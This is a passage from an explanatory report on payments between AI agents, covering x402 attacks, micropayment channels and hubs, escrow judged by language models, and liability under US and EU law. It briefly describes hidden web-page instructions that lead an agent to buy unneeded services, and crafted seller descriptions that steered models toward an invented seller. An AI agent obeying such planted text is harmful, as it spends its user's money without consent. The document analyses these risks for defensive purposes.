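### Payments that somebody else uses or redirects

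An x402 authorisation on Base specifies the buyer, the seller and the amount, but not who may submit it, so anyone who sees it can submit it before the service does. Li and colleagues did this on a test network, and the transfer succeeded. When the service then tried to settle, the nonce was already used, so it refused to deliver even though the buyer had paid.

The money still goes to the seller, not the attacker. The attacker must also be able to read the request. Encryption protects it in transit, but many companies pass decrypted requests through other software, such as logging tools, before they reach the server. A seller can limit the harm by checking the blockchain for the transfer before refusing the buyer.

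A buyer can also attach a payment to a different request from the one it was signed for. Suppose the database company sells two packs for 8 dollars each, one open to everyone and one for licensed customers, and the agent's authorisation does not specify a pack. The buyer could obtain the terms for the open pack, sign the payment, and attach it to a request for the licensed one. The company would receive its 8 dollars but hand over data it meant to restrict.

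*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* tested this attack 100 times against its own merchant, and it worked every time. None of Coinbase's four official kits reliably checked that a payment was for the requested address. The Java kit compared that address with an unsigned field in the payment message, which the buyer could therefore edit. Of 868 websites in Coinbase's catalogue of paid services, 331 sold at least two things at the same price. These sites might be exposed, but some may make their own checks that would stop an attacker.

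The proposed fix adds a hash of the whole request to what the buyer signs. Sellers using today's x402 can instead record which item each set of terms was for and check that record before delivering.

The seller cannot take more than the agent signed for, but it can reject the payment and reply with a higher price. Software that automatically pays the price in any 402 reply could then spend far more than the user expected. The agent should check each new set of terms against the user's mandate, as it did the first.

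Web caches cause a simpler leak. A cache stores copies of answers so that a website need not generate them again. Li and colleagues put a common cache in front of a paid service, and it gave the stored answer to all 1,000 visitors who had not paid. When the seller marked its answers "do not store", none of these visitors got one. The three kits they audited did not add this mark automatically.

An agent may also pay the wrong seller even when the payment itself works correctly. Li and colleagues copied a public catalogue of x402 services and added an invented seller with a carefully written description to each category. Three language models chose the invented seller in 69 to 72 percent of cases.

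### When the facilitator fails or refuses

Wang and colleagues derived eight rules that a facilitator should follow. For example, it should reject expired authorisations, limit the fees it pays, and report success only after the blockchain has recorded the transfer. They tested 15 facilitators by sending them deliberately faulty payments between the researchers' own accounts. Together, these facilitators handled 99 percent of the x402 payments in the study's data.

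Every facilitator broke at least one rule. The team counted 49 violations and 31 vulnerabilities, many of which it did not exploit fully because that would have harmed others.

| Problem | Facilitators affected | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer gets goods without paying | 2 confirmed, 10 more at high risk | The seller |
| An attacker takes the facilitator's own money | 1 confirmed | The facilitator |
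| An attacker makes the facilitator pay for costly computing | 3 confirmed | The facilitator |
| An attacker wastes fees until service stops | All 15 at high risk | The facilitator and everyone who depends on it |

In one of the two confirmed cases of getting goods for free, a facilitator reported successful payments from a wallet without enough money. The theft was possible because one facilitator signed the buyer's instruction with its own key without checking it. Whether the ten high-risk cases lead to losses depends on the seller, since a seller that delivers only after settlement is confirmed is safe from most of them. By early February 2026, Coinbase and two other companies had confirmed six of the vulnerabilities and fixed some.

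Facilitators can also fail under load. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* reports a test in which a seller of AI-generated text received 50 requests in a second, while its facilitator settled at most ten payments a second. The seller sent all 50 answers but collected payment for five. It should have refused orders that the facilitator could not settle.

A facilitator cannot redirect an honest buyer's payment or take more than the buyer signed for. But it can refuse valid payments, delay them, or report a false result, whether by mistake, under legal pressure or to favour certain customers. Sellers often have no alternative ready. More than 93 percent of the 53,576 sellers that Wang and colleagues observed used only one facilitator. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* found that one operator settled payments for 195 of 263 active sellers on Base, or 74 percent.

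A seller can check payments directly on the blockchain, arrange a second facilitator, or run its own. On Base, if one facilitator refuses an authorisation, the seller can give it to another, because the authorisation doesn't name who may submit it. For the same reason, an observer can submit it first. Tying each authorisation to one facilitator would prevent that but make it harder for the seller to get around a refusal.

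On Solana, the agent signs a transaction that names the facilitator's account as the fee payer, so to switch facilitators, the seller has to ask the agent for a new signature. The agent should first make sure the old transaction has expired, since otherwise both facilitators could settle and the user would pay 16 dollars for the 8-dollar pack.

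## Paying for thousands of small purchases

Buying the 2,000 queries as one pack saved the research agent the fees on 2,000 separate payments, but the agent had to decide in advance how many queries it needed. If it had finished after 1,200, it would have wasted $3.20. It also had to trust the database company with all $8 up front. Paying for each query separately would avoid both problems. People have tried to make micropayments work on the web since the 1990s. The fixed fee on a card payment is 75 times the price of one query, but fixed fees are only part of why those attempts failed.

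### The cost of deciding

In *Micropayments and Mental Transaction Costs* (1999), the computer scientist Nick Szabo argued that small payments would fail even if the payment system cost nothing, because buyers would still have to decide whether each item is worth its price. This takes effort because they don't know how much money they will need later, can't fully judge a product before paying, and can compare only a few of the alternatives. Szabo called this effort a mental transaction cost. Deciding whether to buy a one-cent web page can easily take more than a cent's worth of attention. In a 2006 post on his blog, Unenumerated, he called these costs the main reason consumers prefer flat rates.

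Bills for thousands of small purchases are hard to check, because a short summary lets a seller hide many tiny false charges and a complete list is too long for anyone to read.

Szabo doubted that handing the decisions to "intelligent agents" would help. Someone else programs the agent, so the user would have to check whose interests it serves, which might take as much effort as reading the full bill. People also find it hard to state their preferences to software, because they often discover what they want only when they see it. By contrast, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that agents can judge small purchases much faster than people, and that users can set a policy instead of approving each payment.

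The survey is right about the number of decisions. If the user spends two minutes setting the 20-dollar budget, that comes to 0.06 seconds of attention per query. The agent can also read a 2,000-line bill, which solves much of the problem with long bills. But the user still has to decide what the report is worth, and a budget gives the agent little information about that. Szabo described a personal budget as a crude copy of a person's preferences. The agent can't tell from a 20-dollar ceiling whether the user would prefer a slightly worse report for 10 dollars.

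Deciding whether to buy a query also costs money. At 10 dollars per million output tokens, the price of one query pays for 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words of reasoning. An agent that reasons longer than that spends more on the decision than on the data. The agent should therefore decide once how to search, then let ordinary code buy the queries under a fixed price limit.

Szabo thought that charging per unit up to a fixed total, as with a prepaid phone card, would help buyers who worry about running out of money. Most of the payment methods below work this way.

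### PayWord

Three years before Szabo's paper, *PayWord and MicroMint*, by the cryptographers Rivest and Shamir, described a way to make the payments themselves very cheap. Their PayWord scheme uses a chain of hashes to let a user sign once and then pay many times without signing again. A hash is easy to compute, but nobody can work backwards from it to the data that produced it. Each payment is normally worth one cent, but PayWord allows other values, so the research agent could use it as follows.

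1. The agent picks a random number, w2000. It hashes w2000 to get w1999, hashes that to get w1998, and continues until it reaches w0.
2. It signs a message that contains w0, the database company's name, the date and the value of each step, 0.4 cents. It sends this to the company.
3. With its first query it reveals w1. The company hashes w1 and checks that the result is w0. With the second query the agent reveals w2, which must hash to w1, and so on.
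4. At the end of the day the company sends the signed message and the last value it received to a broker, a firm that has an account for the user. If that value is w2000, the broker hashes it 2,000 times, arrives at w0, pays the company 8 dollars and charges the user.

If the agent stops after 1,200 queries, the company holds w1200 and can collect $4.80. It can't claim more because it would have to find a number that hashes to w1200. The agent can also pay for several queries at once. If it reveals w5 right after w2, it pays for three.

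In 1996, Rivest and Shamir estimated that a typical workstation could sign two messages or compute 20,000 hashes per second. At those speeds, signing 2,000 separate payments would have taken almost 17 minutes, while computing a chain of 2,000 hashes for the same payments would have taken a tenth of a second.

A PayWord payment includes no description of the purchase, so the company could take the 0.4 cents and send nothing. Rivest and Shamir compared this to losing a nickel in a broken candy machine and expected buyers to avoid sellers who cheat. If the company answers before it gets the next value, the company is the one that risks a loss.

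PayWord also relies on credit. The broker gives each user a certificate, usually for a month, and stops renewing it if the user doesn't pay. Sellers don't contact the broker during a purchase, so a user can exceed a daily limit by buying from many sellers at once. The broker may then refuse to pay, and the sellers bear part of the loss. Rivest and Shamir also describe a prepaid version, but it requires the user to contact the broker before buying from each new seller.

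### A payment channel with the same numbers

A payment channel replaces the broker's credit with a deposit. The research agent locks $8 in an escrow contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it only under fixed rules. With each query, the agent sends the database company a voucher, a signed running total that rises by 0.4 cents each time. The company keeps only the latest voucher and submits it when the agent has finished. The contract then pays the company and returns the rest to the agent. After 1,200 queries, the company would get $4.80 and the agent $3.20.

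The channel needs one transaction to open and one to close. At 0.16 cents each, the average for x402 payments on Base, the two would cost about a third of a cent, compared with $3.18 for paying for 2,000 queries separately. Opening a channel takes more computation than a simple transfer, so the channel's actual cost is probably somewhat higher. The translation is a single purchase, so the agent would gain nothing by opening a channel for it.

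Neither side can lose much. The company can't claim more than the agent has signed for, and the agent can't take back the deposit as long as the company watches the channel. If the agent sends the voucher first, the company can keep 0.4 cents without answering. If the company answers first, the agent can leave without paying the 0.4 cents. Signing vouchers less often saves work but puts more money at risk.

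| Queries per voucher | Vouchers for 2,000 queries | Most that the side that goes first can lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.4 cents |
| 10 | 200 | 4 cents |
| 100 | 20 | 40 cents |
| 2,000 | 1 | 8 dollars |

Losing 40 cents matters little to one buyer, but a dishonest seller that takes 40 cents from each of 10,000 agents makes 4,000 dollars. If the agents signed a voucher for every query, the seller would make only 40 dollars. According to Tempo's *MPP Sessions*, checking a voucher's signature takes microseconds, so sellers of data have little reason to ask for larger vouchers.

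### MPP sessions

The Machine Payments Protocol calls a channel of this kind a session. Tempo, the company behind the blockchain on which most sessions run, compares a session to paying at a petrol pump, which reserves an amount on the card and then charges the final sum. The agent sends a request, receives code 402 with the payment terms, opens a channel and repeats the request. Every request after that includes a voucher.

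MPP's *Sessions* gives the example of a model provider that charges 0.0025 cents per token, so a deposit of 10 dollars covers 400,000 tokens. The agent signs a voucher for each chunk of text it receives and gets any unspent deposit back at the end. This suits purchases whose final price nobody knows in advance.

A session takes exactly two transactions, as Tempo promises, only if the seller waits until the end to collect. Sellers can also collect along the way, for instance after every 10 dollars of use or every minute. MPP's *An improved sessions experience* lists the gas used by each step, gas being the unit in which many blockchains charge for work. One collection uses 301,631 units, slightly more than the 294,425 for opening a channel, so collecting every minute protects the seller but brings back some of the fees. If the database company collected only after 10 dollars of use, as in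 one of MPP's samples, the 8-dollar job would never reach the threshold, and the company would collect everything at closing.

Stripe lets sellers charge for sessions in steps smaller than a cent but won't settle less than one cent. So the database company can't collect from an agent that asks one or two questions and leaves. It could collect after three, when the total is 1.2 cents.

MPP's software lets the user cap the deposit in each channel, but the cap doesn't limit the total across channels. An agent with a cap of 8 dollars can open three channels and lock up 24 dollars. As with AP2, somebody still has to keep the running total.

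### The "up to" and batch schemes in x402

The x402 payment described earlier uses a scheme called "exact", in which the buyer signs for the advertised price. x402's *Payment Schemes* describes two others. In one, called "up to", the buyer signs a maximum for one request, and the seller charges for what the buyer used. In an example from Base, the buyer authorises 10 cents and the seller charges 4.

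This would work for the research agent's 20 calls to the model, which cost 20 cents on average but vary with the amount of reasoning. The agent could sign for up to 50 cents per call, and no call could cost more than that. But the signature doesn't show how much text the model processed, so a dishonest provider could charge the full 50 cents every time, and the agent would pay 10 dollars instead of 4. A lower ceiling reduces the possible overcharge, though an honest provider may then have to cut the answer short.

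Each "up to" payment still settles separately, so the scheme doesn't help with very small amounts. The batch scheme, which *Introducing x402 Batch Settlement* (d'Argent, Roscoe and colleagues, 2026) announced in May, does help. The buyer makes a deposit and signs vouchers, each a cumulative "I owe you" for the total so far, as in an MPP session. According to x402, the advertised price is a ceiling, so the seller can charge less for any request. The seller's software then claims money from many channels in one transaction, up to 100 of them in the sample code, and moves the total to the seller's wallet in another.

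Developers should check the deposit size before using the scheme. x402's *Batch Settlement* sets the default at five times the price of one request. For a 0.4-cent query that is 2 cents, so an agent would make 400 deposits to buy 2,000 queries. At 0.16 cents per deposit, the fees would total 64 cents. A single deposit of 2,000 times the price avoids the repeated fees but locks up all 8 dollars at the start.

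### Why hubs appear

A channel connects only two parties. Connecting every pair of n agents takes n(n − 1)/2 channels, so 10 agents need 45 and 1,000 agents need 499,500. Channels in MPP and x402 carry money in only one direction, so agents that both buy and sell would need twice as many.

If each agent has one channel with a hub that passes payments on, rather than one with every other agent, 1,000 agents need only 1,000 channels. Few markets need a channel between every pair, but a hub still greatly reduces the number. In *Bajillion*, O'Grady and Policharla (2026) expect millions of agents to buy from thousands of services. Connecting one million agents directly to each of 1,000 services would take a billion channels, compared with about a million through a hub. Rivest and Shamir had already imagined only a few brokers in the whole country.

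The hub has to lock up money too. If 1,000 agents each spend $8 a day at the database company and the hub settles with the company once a day, the hub needs $8,000 in its channel to the company. At 5 percent annual interest, this costs about $1.10 a day, which is little for a busy seller. But keeping a channel open to each of thousands of sellers that seldom sell anything is expensive.

### Netting

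A hub that holds everyone's deposits doesn't need a channel for each seller. It can add up all payments for a period and move only the differences, which is called netting. Suppose the research agent owes the database company 8 dollars and the translator 5. The database company also owes the translator 6 dollars for other work, and the translator owes the company 3 dollars for queries. These debts total 22 dollars, but after netting, the research agent pays 13, the company receives 5 and the translator receives 8. The hub settles thousands of payments with these three changes of balance.

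Circle runs a hub of this kind, described in *How batched settlement works*. The buyer deposits USDC once and can then pay any seller that uses the service. For each purchase, the buyer signs a payment, the hub checks it and sets the money aside, and the seller delivers at once. The hub later settles many payments in one transaction. Circle estimates that this makes payments as small as a ten-thousandth of a cent worthwhile, compared with a minimum of about one cent, depending on the blockchain, for payments that settle individually.

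Users have to trust the program that calculates the balances. Circle runs it on sealed hardware from Amazon, and the contract that holds the deposits rejects any batch without the hardware's signature. Circle's staff can't extract the signing key, so users depend on Amazon's hardware and on the correctness of the program, but much less on the honesty of Circle's employees.

O'Grady and Policharla designed Bajillion so that users need to trust the operator even less. The buyer signs the total it has paid each seller since the last settlement, and the operator signs too, as a promise that the seller will get the money. Every few minutes, the operator submits the net result, and a committee checks it against the buyers' signatures before it reaches the blockchain. As long as most of the committee is honest, the operator can leave payments out, but it can't take money that a buyer didn't sign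 for or send a payment to somebody else.

This arrangement suits agents that disappear after a job. Some earlier designs were safe only if every user with a balance, including buyers, kept checking the operator's records. In Bajillion, only sellers have to check. But an agent can't spend money it has just earned until the next settlement. If the translator wanted to use its 5 dollars to buy database queries, it might have to wait a few minutes.

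| Method | Money locked up | Fees | Who trusts whom | Sellers it can serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid balance with a seller | The buyer's unused credit | One payment per top-up; 53 cents for 8 dollars by card | The buyer trusts the seller with the unused credit | One |
| Payment channel | A deposit, which the buyer gets back if unused | At least two blockchain transactions | Each side risks one voucher, if the seller watches the channel | One per deposit |
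| Netting through a hub | One deposit for all sellers | A small share of each batch | Everybody trusts the hub, or the hardware or committee that checks it | Every member of the hub |
| Ordinary credit | None by the buyer; the seller waits for its money | One payment per bill | The seller trusts the buyer for the whole unpaid bill | Only sellers that know the buyer or its principal |

The methods overlap. According to MPP, its planned sessions over the Lightning network will work as a prepaid balance. The agent pays a deposit, the seller subtracts each purchase, and the agent gets a refund at the end. PayWord combines credit with a hub.

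For the market report, the agent could use one payment channel for the database and another for the model provider, and buy the translation with a single payment. A company whose agents use the same database every day would probably find a monthly bill simpler. A hub makes more sense for an agent that asks hundreds of sellers one question each, since it would otherwise need a new channel for each seller.

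### When a channel or hub fails

In a one-way channel the total only rises, so the database company gains nothing by submitting an old voucher. The buyer, however, can ask the blockchain to close the channel without involving the company. On Tempo, the company then has 15 minutes to submit its latest voucher. After that the buyer can withdraw everything the company hasn't collected, including payment for queries it has already answered. The company isn't notified, so MPP's documentation advises checking for such requests every minute. A company whose servers are down for 20 minutes could lose the whole 8 dollars. The sample code for x402 allows a day, which is safer for the seller.

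The company can also lose its vouchers, so both protocols' documentation warns against keeping them only in a server's memory. If the company has collected 3 dollars and a server restart then erases the later vouchers, it can't prove that it is owed the other 5 dollars.

In a two-way channel, payments also flow back, so an old total can favour either side, and both have to keep watching in case the other submits one. An agent that shuts down after its job can't keep watching, so one-way channels suit it better.

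If the research agent crashes halfway through the job, the company can still submit the last voucher and collect 4 dollars. The other 4 stay in the contract until someone closes the channel, because MPP channels don't expire. To close it, the user needs the agent's key and a record of which channels it opened. Without that record, a restarted agent may also open a second channel and lock up another 8 dollars, leaving too little of the 20-dollar budget for the rest of the job. Sellers using x402's batch scheme can have their software refund idle channels automatically.

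If the company vanishes, the agent can ask for its money back, but it has to wait 15 minutes on Tempo or a day under the x402 sample. An agent with a report due in an hour may need the money sooner.

When a hub stops, all its members must stop trading through it, and some may lose money. If Bajillion's operator leaves out payments it promised, a seller can prove the omission, and the system shuts down. Everyone can then withdraw their balance from the last settlement, but the sellers don't get the missing payments. Suppose 500 agents each spend 8 dollars at the database company between two settlements. The company then has 4,000 dollars at risk, compared with 2 dollars if each agent had its own channel and paid after every query. O'Grady and Policharla suggest that sellers set a limit on how much they are willing to lose and wait for the next settlement once they reach it. An operator could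 also keep an insurance fund.

Channels can also depend on an intermediary. A seller using x402's batch scheme may let its facilitator sign the claims, which is easier to set up. But the seller then has to empty its old channels before changing facilitators, which is impossible if the old facilitator is no longer available. x402's documentation recommends that sellers keep the signing key themselves.

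An agent can spread its deposits too thin. Suppose the research agent divides its 20 dollars equally among ten data sellers so that it can buy from any of them immediately. Each 2-dollar deposit covers 500 queries at 0.4 cents each. If the agent then needs 2,000 queries from one seller, it has enough money, but most of it is in channels with other sellers. A seller that responds can close its channel at once, but if a seller doesn't respond, the agent has to wait to get its money back. It is usually better to open a channel only when the agent is ready to buy, and to start with a small deposit. On Tempo, adding money to an open channel uses about a sixth as much gas as opening one, so the agent could start with 2 dollars and add more as the search goes on.

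## Making sure payment matches delivery, and who bears a loss

Channels and hubs limit how much a buyer or seller can lose, but they track only money. Suppose the research agent pays the translator 5 dollars, the payment settles, and the translator then sends nothing or a translation with half the figures wrong. The payment record would look the same if the work had been excellent, because it shows only that the 5 dollars moved. Zhang and colleagues count this separation of payment from service among the main problems of blockchain payments between agents.

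The order of payment and work determines who bears the loss when a step fails. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*, ran x402's reference software on a private test blockchain and made some steps fail on purpose. When the seller worked before collecting payment, it went unpaid in both failures they tried. When the seller collected first, the buyer paid and got nothing both times.

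### Ways to tie payment to the work

Paying after delivery is a form of credit, so it suits a translator that knows the user but not one dealing with a stranger's agent.

Paying in parts limits the risk to one part, as vouchers do in a payment channel. With ten parts at 50 cents each, either side can lose at most 50 cents, provided each part is useful on its own. If an agent translating a report stops after nine parts, the user has paid $4.50 for a report without its conclusions. The user's agent also has to judge each part before paying for the next.

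In escrow, a third party or a blockchain contract holds the money until somebody decides who should get it. *TessPay* (2026) argues for checking the work before paying for expensive purchases. Some x402 payments already go through escrow. In the Agent Commerce Protocol, as Xiong and colleagues describe it, the buyer's money goes into a single contract shared by all jobs. The contract later pays the seller, minus fees for the platform and the evaluator.

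A cryptographic exchange makes the payment and the result depend on the same secret number, so the seller cannot take the money without releasing the result.

| Method | What the buyer risks | What the seller risks | Who judges the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay first | Paying $5 for nothing | Little, unless the buyer can reverse the payment | Nobody |
| Pay after | Little | Working for nothing | The buyer |
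| Pay in parts | 50 cents, or an unfinished text | 50 cents | The buyer, part by part |
| Escrow | The judge approves bad work | The judge rejects good work or never answers | The judge |
| Cryptographic exchange | Paying for poor work | Little, apart from the cost of special hardware | Nobody |

### Escrow depends on its judge

Under ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard for jobs between agents, the buyer chooses an evaluator and locks the payment in a contract. The seller submits a reference to its work. If the evaluator approves, the contract pays the seller. If the evaluator rejects the work or gives no answer before the job expires, the buyer gets a refund.

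Sun, Xiong and colleagues tested the contract on a task with only one right answer, computing the hash of a document, and made some evaluators misbehave. The contract paid for all 12 wrong answers and only 8 of the 16 right ones. These results show that the contract carries out whatever the evaluator decides, but they do not estimate how often evaluators cheat, because the researchers chose the misbehaviour. When a program checked the hash before payment, the contract paid for no wrong answers but still left 8 of the 16 right ones unpaid. It paid for all 16 only when sellers could start the checking program themselves.

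No program can check a translation this way, so a person or an AI model has to judge it. An AI judge is cheap enough for a 5-dollar job. Sun, Xiong and colleagues asked 14 language models to rate 120 answers that people had already rated for helpfulness. People had rated 72 of the answers below the pass mark and 48 as good enough. A small model, Qwen3.5 2B, approved 57 of the 72 poor answers and did not approve 4 of the 48 good ones. The larger Qwen3.5 9B approved 19 poor answers and did not approve 19 good ones. Qwen3.6 Plus, which runs on its maker's servers, approved 16 poor answers and did not approve 25 good ones.

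If 10 of every 100 translations are bad and the judge makes mistakes as often as Qwen3.5 9B, it would release payment for about 3 of the bad translations and withhold it for about 36 of the 90 good ones. Honest translators would be better off without such a judge. The strongest models may judge more accurately, and people also disagree about answers close to the pass mark.

Adding judges helps less when they make the same mistakes, as models tend to do. Sun, Xiong and colleagues paired Qwen3.5 9B with Gemma 4 E4B, a Google model, and required both to approve. Among the poor answers on which both gave a usable vote, Qwen approved 17, and Gemma approved all of those too. If the errors of n judges have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the panel is equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. With ρ = 0.5, seven judges are equivalent to 1.75 independent ones, and no panel is equivalent to more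 than two.

A translator could also bribe the judge. Suppose a false approval is worth g to the translator, t judges must approve, and each has posted a bond b that it loses with probability q if it approves bad work. Bribery doesn't pay if b is greater than g/(tq). For a 5-dollar translation with one judge and a one-in-ten chance of exposure, the bond must exceed 50 dollars. If nobody can prove that a translation was bad, q is close to zero and no affordable bond is large enough.

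### A402, step by step

*A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "atomic service channel", a cryptographic exchange built on a payment channel. "Atomic" means that the work, the payment and the delivery either all happen or none do.

The design needs two sealed processors, like those a model provider could use to sign its usage counts. One runs the seller's service, and the other runs a vault that manages the agent's channels. Each processor first proves to the other which program it is running. The agent then locks a deposit on the blockchain. The purchase of a $5 translation then goes as follows.

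1. The vault marks 5 dollars of the deposit as locked and sends the request to the translator. The channel accepts no other request in the meantime. If no valid reply arrives in time, the vault unlocks the money.
2. The translator's sealed processor runs the translation program, picks a random secret number t and encrypts the translation with it. It also computes T, a public value from which nobody can work out t, and an adaptor signature, which is a signature on the payment that stays invalid until somebody adds t. It sends the vault the encrypted text, T and the incomplete signature.
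3. The vault checks that adding t would make the signature valid, then signs a conditional approval of the payment. It cannot read the translation yet.
4. The translator sends t to the vault. The vault decrypts the translation, credits the translator with 5 dollars and passes the text to the agent. The channel can then take the next request.

If the vault stops responding after step 3, the translator can still collect through the blockchain, but only by publishing the completed signature. In the type of signature A402 uses, the completed signature equals the incomplete one plus t. The vault can subtract the incomplete signature to get t and decrypt the text, so the translator can't get paid without revealing t.

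As with other payment channels, the seller has to watch the blockchain in case the agent closes the channel with an old balance.

In tests, A402 handled up to 2,875 requests per second and took about 0.35 seconds for each. The tests ran on one server and replaced the seller's work with a 0.2-second pause, so they measured the protocol but not real work on sealed hardware. At the researchers' assumed prices, opening and closing a channel on Ethereum cost $3.35, compared with $95.02 for 100 separate x402 payments. This overstates A402's advantage, since many x402 payments use cheaper blockchains. On Base, 100 payments cost 16 cents, at 0.16 cents each. A channel would also cost less on a cheaper blockchain, but Ethereum's $3.35 is too much to add to a single $5 translation.

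### What A402 cannot settle

A402 ensures that an approved program ran and that its output reached the vault. A translation program may still translate badly, and a database program could run correctly but return prices that are a year out of date. The agent can read the output only after it has committed to paying for it, and the exchange has no step for returning poor work.

The protection is also weaker if the translator's program sends the text to a language model on another company's servers. The sealed processor then proves only that the program made the call and returned the response it received.

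The formal guarantee covers only the vault and the seller, so the agent still needs the vault to pass on the result. The vault's owner cannot change the sealed program but can switch the machine off or block its messages. Li, Wang and colleagues also assume that nobody can extract secrets from the hardware, for instance by measuring how long its operations take.

A402 is therefore most useful for computations, where the seller only has to run the right program. A buyer of translations still needs a judge of quality, a seller with a reputation to lose, or a legal claim.

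### What AP2's records prove in a dispute

Whoever decides a dispute has to establish what the two sides agreed to. A purchase through AP2 leaves four signed records: the Checkout Mandate and its receipt for the goods, and the Payment Mandate and its receipt for the money. AP2 requires the following checks.

1. Verify the Checkout Mandate as the seller should have done, including the user's conditions if the user was absent.
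2. Recompute the hash of the seller's signed checkout, to detect any change to the goods or the price.
3. Confirm that the Checkout Receipt refers to the hash of this Checkout Mandate.
4. Verify the Payment Mandate as the payment processor should have done, using the checkout hash from the Checkout Mandate. This ties the payment to the order.
5. Confirm that the Payment Receipt refers to the hash of this Payment Mandate.

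If the user was present, these records show which goods and price the user approved. A user who approved a Dutch translation cannot credibly claim to have ordered a Danish one. If the user was absent, the records show the conditions the user signed and the purchase the agent made. The seller saw only the order and the conditions the agent had to disclose, so it may not have known what else the user wanted.

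The receipts show that the seller accepted the order and that the processor accepted the payment. AP2 has no receipt for delivery, so all five checks succeed even if the translator sent nothing. The translator could sign a hash of the file it delivers, and the agent could sign a confirmation that the file arrived. These records would prove delivery but not the quality of the translation.

Public feedback on agents has a similar gap. Sun, Xiong and colleagues examined 219 feedback documents linked to the ERC-8004 registry and found that only two contained a structured reference to a payment, and none identified a job in the fields they searched.

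Whoever decides the dispute also has to obtain the records. The agent and the seller hold the two records about the goods, while the agent, the wallet, the payment processor and sometimes the card network hold the two about the money. A bank handling a card dispute may therefore have to ask the seller or the agent's provider for the order, and either may not want to provide it. The specification doesn't cover automatic retrieval of the records, how long companies must keep them, or the rules for deciding who wins.

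### US law on an agent's mistakes

The translation purchase could go wrong in at least three ways. The agent could misread a request for Danish and order Dutch. An attacker could hide instructions in a web page that lead the agent to buy a translation nobody needs. The translator could promise a text checked by a human and deliver raw machine output.

In each case, the agent has probably made a binding contract for its user. Almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed their actions. Section 10 lets an individual undo an error made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that agent gave no chance to correct it. The individual must report the error promptly and must not have benefited from the purchase. This rule fits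 a person who types 100 instead of 10 into an automated shop, but its wording leaves unclear whether it protects a user whose own software made the error.

Regulation E limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers made by debit card or from a bank account. *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, makes an exception when a consumer gives a card to someone, such as a family member or co-worker, and lets them make transfers. If that person exceeds their authority, the consumer is "fully liable" until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

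If the exception covers agents, the user pays for the Dutch translation, and probably also for the one the attacker induced. The case is different if an attacker tricks the agent into revealing the card number and then uses it, because the same comments treat a transfer as unauthorised if the person making it obtained the card from the consumer by fraud. A bank could object that the attacker obtained the number from the agent, not the consumer.

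Lawyers and banks disagree about the exception. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, treats it as largely settled that users who hand over their credentials are responsible for what follows. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) worries that banks could have to pay instead, because Regulation E also makes them liable for errors such as incorrect transfers. Chargeflow, a company that handles card disputes, had found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents by November 2026.

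Goodwin's reading seems more likely to prevail. If a company runs the agent, the company is a person the user gave authority to. If the user runs it, the agent is arguably a tool, and the user made the payment. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly about Perplexity's shopping assistant, but under a hacking law, so its ruling does not decide the question for payments.

Credit cards give consumers more protection. Under CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, part of Regulation Z, a consumer can dispute a charge made by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority, or a charge for goods or services that the consumer did not accept or the seller did not deliver as agreed. The consumer has 60 days from the first statement showing the charge to notify the bank in writing. The bank must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles and at most 90 days, and the consumer can withhold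 the disputed amount until it does.

A user who received nothing has a clear case under this rule, and a user who received raw machine output instead of checked text has a good one. The rule does not cover the quality of an accepted service, so a clumsy translation may not qualify. State law determines what counts as acceptance. Developers should have the agent check a translation before confirming acceptance, because an automatic confirmation could weaken the user's claim.

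The user's case is weak if the translator delivered the Dutch text the agent ordered. The agent probably had apparent authority, though Chargeflow notes that this test is also untried for AI agents. Goodwin expects some users who merely dislike a purchase to claim they never accepted it.

When a bank upholds such a claim, it normally recovers the money from the seller through the card network, in a process called a chargeback. The networks' rules can go further than federal law, for example by allowing disputes over goods that do not match their description. With the 15-dollar fee assumed earlier, a chargeback on a 5-dollar translation costs the seller 20 dollars, the revenue from four sales. According to Goodwin, large sellers can make the agent's provider cover these losses by contract, but small ones seldom have the bargaining power.

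Business accounts have less protection. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a company and its bank can agree on a security procedure. If that procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the company even if nobody authorised it.

Users may also try to recover the loss from the company that provides the agent. Goodwin considers the provider's liability the main unresolved question, which courts would have to decide case by case from what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records survive. Its example is an agent that books a flight matching every instruction but leaving the user one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. Visa requires providers of agent payments to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce the limits and keep records. A provider that complies avoids Visa's fines, but its customers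 can still bring claims against it.

### EU law and stablecoins

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2, Directive 2015/2366) was written for payments that people start themselves. Article 97 requires strong customer authentication, meaning at least two independent proofs, such as a phone and a fingerprint. For online payments, it must also be tied to a specific amount and payee. An agent shopping while its user is asleep cannot supply the fingerprint, and the user may not know the amount or payee beforehand.

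Sellers can avoid this with merchant-initiated payments, which they charge under a permission that the user authenticated once. How much an EU user can recover depends partly on whether an agent's purchase counts as merchant-initiated. Articles 76 and 77 give users eight weeks to reclaim such a payment if the permission did not state the exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. This helps a user who is charged 50 dollars for a 5-dollar translation, but not one who gets a bad translation at the agreed price.

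If the user authenticated the exact payment, the bank will normally treat it as authorised, and the user has to pursue the seller. Under Article 74 of PSD2, the user bears no loss from an unauthorised payment if the bank did not require strong authentication, unless the user acted fraudulently. PSD2 does not mention AI agents, and the EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on how it applies to them.

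A new Payment Services Regulation will replace much of PSD2. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the agreed text is more precise about when strong authentication applies and clearer about merchant-initiated payments. Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to none. Parliament still had to vote. The software company Finologee expects most of the rules to apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so even if it is published in January 2027, they would not apply until autumn 2028.

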